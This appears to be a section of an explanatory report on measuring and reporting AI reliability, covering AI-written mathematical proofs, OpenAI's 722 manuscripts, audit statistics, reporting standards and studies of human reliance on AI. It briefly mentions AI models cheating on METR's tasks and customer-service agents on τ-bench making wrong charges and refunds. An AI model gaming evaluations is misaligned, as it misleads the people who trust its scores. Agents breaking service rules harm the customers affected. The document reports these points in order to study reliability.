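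The gap between two and zero is, alone, weak evidence that Astra is better, since a model that fails on all 68 could still have a success rate of up to about 4%. Repeated attempts were more informative. Astra disproved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and proved the other in all four. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, it resolved three more conjectures at least once, but it completed 172 attempts on 56 others without success. Astra was thus much more like System A from earlier, which always gets the same questions right, than like a system with a 3% chance on every problem. A user with a new problem therefore can't expect one of 33 attempts to work.

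The 3% probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because the model may have to spend part of its budget proving standard results that Lean's library lacks.

A success rate of 3% sounds worse than the two out of ten in the first First Proof trials, but the failures were of different kinds:

| Test | Problems | Answers put forward as proofs | Right | Right, as share of problems | Not right, as share of answers |
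|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, organizers' trials | 10 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 80% |
| Aletheia | 700 | 200 graded | 13 | 1.9% | 93.5% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, Astra | 68 | 2 | 2 | 3% | 0% |

When a system failed on FrontierMath Erdős, it ran out of budget without presenting a proof. In the other two tests, people had to read and reject wrong proofs, eight in the First Proof trials and 137 from Aletheia. Mathematicians had to grade about 15 of Aletheia's answers for each meaningfully correct one. People without much expertise can safely use a system that solves few problems but presents only verified proofs. They may get no use from a system that solves more problems if it also presents many wrong proofs and they can't tell which ones are wrong.

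The 0% is mostly due to Lean, which rejected any faulty proof before anyone could count it as an answer. It doesn't show that Astra never claims a false proof. If asked to prove the same 68 conjectures in English, Astra might well produce dozens of wrong proofs.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The largest case is also the hardest to assess. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased internal model, which had also found the Navier–Stokes proof. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company consulted an independent group of mathematicians on how to publish them. The manuscripts form 372 *families*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that a family can contain a principal result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. Most results came from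 one fixed procedure, which used, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Its title gives 719 rather than 722 because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

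OpenAI also revised 14 other studies. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and one outdated citation among the changes. Some but not all of these are harmless, so the 14 can't simply be counted as errors along with the three withdrawn studies.

Three out of 722 is 0.4%, which would be an excellent error rate if it were one. But it counts only the errors that someone had found after a day. The number found depends on how many manuscripts people had checked and how many of the errors in them they caught. Three discoveries are compatible with very different error rates (the shares in the first two columns are invented):

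| Manuscripts checked | Errors caught in those manuscripts | Faulty manuscripts implied | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 3 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 75% | 20 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 60% | 100 | 13.9% |

According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, and a representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification. Neither statement shows which row is closest to the truth.

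Outside readers covered only a small part of the release in its first days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field, number theory. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported three withdrawals. The number may have stayed at three because the manuscripts are good or because few people have finished reading them.

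Liu reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived revision. The error rate for these eleven preprints is therefore 100% if any nontrivial mistake in a proof counts as an error, and 0% if only a false main conclusion counts. Neither rate can be applied to the rest of the release, because the eleven weren't a random sample and the people reporting the result built the tool. Even with a random sample, finding no false conclusions among eleven preprints would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 24%.

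### Why families and failures matter

The three withdrawals also show why manuscripts are a poor unit for counting. One sign error by OpenAI's model led to all three. If another error lies in a result that ten papers rely on, the count of faulty manuscripts will rise by ten. Families group most related papers together, so auditing one principal result from each will give cases that are closer to independent. They still won't be fully independent, since one family may use a result from another, and an alternative proof in the same family may be correct even if the first has an error.

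The problems that the model failed to solve also matter, because the published results alone don't show how often its claimed proofs are right. Suppose that it claimed proofs for 1,000 of the 4,000 problems, OpenAI's checks reduced these to 372 results, and 335 of the 372 are right. The published collection would then be 90% right. But if the checks had discarded only wrong proofs, the model would have been right in 335 of 1,000 claims, or 34%. A mathematician who later uses the model directly, without OpenAI's checks, may have to find the wrong two thirds alone.

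Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model didn't solve, which he regards as a normal part of open science. For estimating reliability, it would be especially useful to know how often the model reported failure and how often it produced a wrong proof that someone then discarded. It would also help to know where the problems came from. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model generated some of them itself, because those problems were very specific or went against what experts believed. If so, the 4,000 problems may be quite unlike those a mathematician would bring to the model.

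### What a random audit would show

To estimate the error rate of the published results, an auditor could draw 100 of the 372 families at random, have specialists referee the main result of each, and publish every verdict. The auditor would first need to decide what counts as an error, such as a false conclusion or a gap that nobody can repair.

If the referees found 10 faulty results, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a Wilson interval of 5.5% to 17.4%, or between about 21 and 65 faulty results across the 372 families. Because the auditor would have examined more than a quarter of the collection, the interval for the collection itself would narrow to about 6% to 16%. The wider interval applies to future results from the same model, but only if OpenAI chooses the problems and filters the answers in the same way.

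It might be better to spend the referees' time on the results without a Lean proof. If about 42% of the principal results have one, some 216 families remain. If 10% of these were wrong and all the formally verified results were true, the overall error rate would be about 6%. The error rate is likely to be higher among the unverified results than overall, because a wrong proof can't pass the Lean check unless someone repairs it. The results with Lean proofs are therefore not representative of the rest.

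An audit of this size would be a lot of work but possible. With two or three referees for each result, it would take 200 to 300 reports, compared with about 80 to 120 for the 39 submissions in the second round of First Proof. The referees would also miss some errors, as OpenAI's own reviewers did, so even a random audit would tend to underestimate the error rate unless someone measures how often referees miss errors and adjusts for it.

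### The next unverified proof

An AI system's score on competition problems is a poor estimate of the chance that its unchecked proof of an open problem is right. Most of the proofs in the organizers' First Proof trials were wrong, and so were most of the answers Aletheia's own checker had let through. Those results are also getting old. By September 2026, Astra could settle problems much harder than the ones Aletheia solved in December 2025. Its false claims may have become rarer too, but none of the four cases measures that.

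Whether a proof is correct probably depends more on how it reached the reader than on which model wrote it. In tests so far, between 6.5% and about 60% of proofs straight from a model were right, depending on the system, the problems and the definition of "right". Proofs that a company has reviewed and chosen to publish are presumably right much more often. Sutherland expects most of OpenAI's manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but expects some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Nobody has yet measured how often they are correct. If a proof has passed Lean, the theorem is almost certainly true as formally stated, and the remaining doubts are whether the formal statement matches the intended problem and whether the result is new.

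The earlier rates may be of little help in judging a particular proof. On November 20, 2026, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a proof, written with heavy use of AI, that fluid flow under the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even without an outside force. It came with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but when Liu wrote his notes, nobody had independently checked it and the numerical part was not public. Aletheia's 6.5% would be a poor guide to whether the proof is right, because two mathematicians worked on it and decided that it was ready to publish. The three withdrawals out of 722 would also be a poor guide, because they count the errors found in a day among hundreds of papers by a different system. Very few proofs are comparable to this one, so for now the best way to find out whether it is right is to check it.

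## Reporting reliability to the people who rely on it

Most people who use an AI system never test it themselves, so they depend on what its developer or an outside tester publishes. The invented assistant is 85% accurate, but a user who sees only that figure won't know that it gets three in ten hard questions wrong.

### What a usable report contains

| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| System and settings | The same model can score very differently in different software. |
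| Task population | A rate describes only the kind of task it came from. |
| How the testers chose the tasks | Picking hard tasks lowers the rate, and dropping failures raises it. |
| Grader and its error rate | A strict or lenient grader can move the rate by ten points or more. |
| Number of questions and runs | Ten runs of 30 questions aren't 300 independent results. |
| Interval | It has to match the use, which is normally generalized accuracy. |
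| Rates by task type | A user's mix of tasks may differ from the test's. |
| Calibration and discrimination | They show whether to take stated confidence literally, and whether it helps find mistakes. |
| Share of questions declined | The assistant could reach 90% by declining the 60 questions on which it is less confident. |
| Tasks the rate doesn't cover | Readers may otherwise apply it to work that nobody tested. |

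Suppose the assistant's questions came from one exam board's past papers, and specialists rechecked the answer key for 50 of them and found one mistake. A report could then read:

> The assistant answered 200 questions from one exam board's past papers, once each, with web search off and default settings. It matched the answer key on 170 (85%, with a 95% interval of 79% to 89%). It got 114 of 120 routine questions right (95%, interval 90% to 98%) and 56 of 80 hard ones (70%, interval 59% to 79%). The testers picked the questions by hand, so the real uncertainty is larger. Specialists rechecked the key for 50 questions and found one mistake. The assistant declined no questions. When it stated 95% confidence, it was right 90% of the time overall but 70% of the time on hard questions. Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only weakly (AUROC 0.64). These rates don't apply to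 other subjects, long tasks or written work such as legal opinions.

Someone who needs at least 80% of answers to be right would use the assistant for any question if told only that it is "85% accurate", but the longer version supports using it only for routine ones. From the longer version, users can also see why they should check a hard answer even when the stated confidence is 95%, and they can reweight the two rates to match their own mix of questions.

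### What published results include

Developers publish results in system cards (documents released with a model), on leaderboards and in blog posts, with no common format. Each major result of 2026 was published with some of the ten items. ARC Prize reported GPT-6 Astra's scores separately for each harness and effort setting, but gave no measure of chance variation.

METR published intervals for GPT-5.6 Sol and showed how its treatment of cheating affected the result. But its procedure doesn't record the model's stated confidence, so users can't tell from the results whether that confidence would help them find the failed tasks. The Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard does list a calibration error next to each accuracy. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts without the problems that its model failed to solve.

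The closest thing to an official US standard is a draft from NIST, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. It is voluntary, and NIST wrote it mainly for the technical staff who run such tests. Its practices fall into three groups:

- **Objectives and benchmarks.** Evaluators define what they want to measure and choose benchmarks that measure it.
- **Running the test.** They design and document a protocol, including the number of trials per question, then track the results and look for bugs.
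- **Analysis and reporting.** They calculate the uncertainty, share the details and qualify their claims.

A public comment by researchers at Princeton University describes the third group in more detail. NIST counts both the choice of questions and the variation between runs as sources of uncertainty, and warns that a statistical analysis may miss the effects of prompt format. NIST also suggests publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

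Evaluators who follow the draft would therefore report many of the ten items. The Princeton researchers point out that the draft doesn't include a request for the system's stated confidence, which evaluators need in order to report calibration or discrimination. They also want claims to include whether a person will check the output, because an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist someone but not to work alone.

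NIST released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until March 31. It doesn't appear to have published a final version by late November, when it released a separate draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) describes the separate draft.

An international network of government AI institutes has also completed its first guidance on automated testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) covers recording the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods, but leaves interpreting the results out of scope. An evaluator could follow it closely and still publish a figure that a user applies to the wrong tasks.

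### Trivial and disastrous errors

A rate of correct conclusions counts a rounding slip and an unsafe bridge design as one error each. The philosopher Paul Humphreys used this to object to reliabilism in a 2020 talk. Durán reconstructs the objection and replies to it in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. Humphreys argues that one terrible error among thousands of good outputs can show that a system is no longer a basis for knowledge, even though it barely changes the system's record, so the seriousness of errors has to count as well as their number. He calls such cases *statistically insignificant but serious errors*.

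Durán's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds into a 1996 flight. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly, so judging by its record, the software was reliable until that flight. But Ariane 5 flew faster, and a velocity value was too large for the 16-bit format the software used to store it.

Durán accepts that the objection is serious, but denies that one such error always justifies withdrawing trust. He thinks the right response depends on the cause:

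- **A random fault.** If the error doesn't recur when someone runs the system again under similar conditions, it may have been bad luck. If the same error recurs, it is probably systematic.
- **Changed conditions.** A face-recognition system may fail when people wear masks. Users should suspend their trust in those conditions until someone restores the old ones or fixes the system.
- **The wrong evidence.** Durán's example is again the network that sorted faces into criminals and non-criminals. Users should stop relying on its high accuracy when better evidence undermines it.
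- **Missing evidence.** NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Nobody had considered this possibility, so Durán relies on experts to examine critical outputs and to overrule the earlier assessment if necessary.

These distinctions help an engineer work out what to fix, but they are less useful for deciding whether to rely on a system. Suppose a medical assistant gives a disastrous answer at random once in every 1,000 runs. A second run would almost never repeat the error, so someone applying the first test would probably blame bad luck. A hospital that used the assistant 10,000 times should still expect about ten disastrous answers. Durán concedes that rerunning a system isn't always possible or sensible, and treats Ariane 5 as a case of wrong evidence instead.

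Humphreys doesn't specify how serious an error has to be, and Durán leaves that to the relevant community. A user can avoid drawing a line by giving each kind of error a cost and calculating the *expected loss*:

expected loss per answer = sum of (rate of each kind of error × its cost)

Take two invented systems. A minor error costs $10 to correct, and a serious one costs $10,000:

| | System E | System F |
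|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Minor errors per 1,000 answers | 45 | 99 |
| Serious errors per 1,000 answers | 5 | 1 |
| Expected loss per answer | $50.45 | $10.99 |

System E makes half as many errors, but its errors cost more than four times as much in total. It makes 54 fewer minor errors and 4 more serious ones, so it would be the better choice only if a serious error cost less than $135. Costs differ between users, so a report should give the number of errors at each level of severity and let readers apply their own costs.

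Serious errors are also the hardest to measure because they are rare. If the figures in the table came from one test of 1,000 answers per system, the Wilson intervals for the serious error rates would be about 0.2% to 1.2% for System E and 0.02% to 0.6% for System F. These intervals overlap, so the test doesn't clearly show which system is worse. Even if none of the invented assistant's 30 mistakes had been serious, 200 answers would only show that its serious error rate was probably below about 1.5%. At $10,000 per serious error, that would still allow an expected loss of up to $150 per answer.

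An average loss can also hide a loss too large for a user to recover from, so reports should list the worst outcomes separately. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to recommend reporting both worst-case outcomes and the distribution of severity. In their study of transcripts from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, the agents' most common rule violations were wrong charges and refunds, a pattern that accuracy scores alone would not have revealed.

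### What people do with reliability figures

A better report helps only if people make better decisions with it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how people use AI answers, explanations and probabilities. The participants were university students in scientific and technical fields who earned money for each correct answer.

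In the first experiment, 27 students each solved up to 16 visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. But the explanation raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

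The researchers told the students that the AI was right about 76% of the time. This was a rough average for two models, one with 87.9% accuracy on a large test set and one that had solved 10 of 16 puzzles. But the students mainly needed to know how often the AI was right when they disagreed with it. The published percentages imply that it was right in 108 of 206 such cases, or 52%. Every student saw the 76% figure, so the experiment can't show what effect it had.

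In the second experiment, the researchers divided 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right six times out of ten. Students without AI got 24.6% right, and those with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what they saw with its answer. The group that saw the AI's probability for each option did best, but the differences between the AI groups could easily have been due to chance.

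The third used the same approach with 80 students and ten logic questions from the LSAT, and the AI was again right on six. This time the kind of support made a clear difference:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Students' accuracy | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected the AI's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
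| Explanation by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Only the students who saw the AI's own explanations beat the 60% they would have got by copying every AI answer. Even they failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. The probabilities may have been unhelpful because the model often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers. If so, showing a model's confidence is of little use when it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well. Cohen and colleagues can't say why explanations helped on one task but not the other, because the models, tasks and explanations all differed.

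*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested whether seeing an AI's probabilities improves people's own judgment once they no longer see them. In the experiment, 300 people without medical training judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They made 100 judgments with the right answer shown after each, then 100 with an AI prediction shown after each, then 180 with neither.

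All the predictions came from one image classifier with about 94% accuracy, but each group of 100 people saw them in a different form. One group saw the original probabilities, which understated the classifier's accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group with the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error, measured as the average squared gap, fell by 0.020 to about 0.041, while the other groups' errors hardly changed. The improvement came from people making less extreme judgments in general, and there was no sign that they had learned which cells were harder to classify. Accuracy rose by about three or four points in every group.

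At the start, the participants classified about 70% of cells correctly but often gave probabilities near 0% or 100%. The cautious AI showed them less certain estimates, which suited their accuracy. The well-calibrated AI was rightly more certain, but copying its certainty would not have helped people who were much less accurate. The result comes from one task and one session, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasts or carries over to other judgments.

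*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* recommends keeping accurate probabilities available and openly labelling any version changed for teaching. It also cites earlier work in which making an AI's stated confidence more extreme improved the decisions people made with its help. The best display for learning may therefore be the wrong one for someone who has to make a decision now.

Together, the experiments give good reasons not to rely on one overall number. A general accuracy figure can be far from the rate that applies when a user disagrees with the AI, and an accurate probability for the AI's answer doesn't measure how confident users should be in their own answers. But none of the experiments compared an overall rate with a fuller report. A developer could test this by telling half of an assistant's users that it is "85% accurate" and the other half that it gets 95% of routine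 questions and 70% of hard ones right, then measuring how many of its mistakes each group catches.
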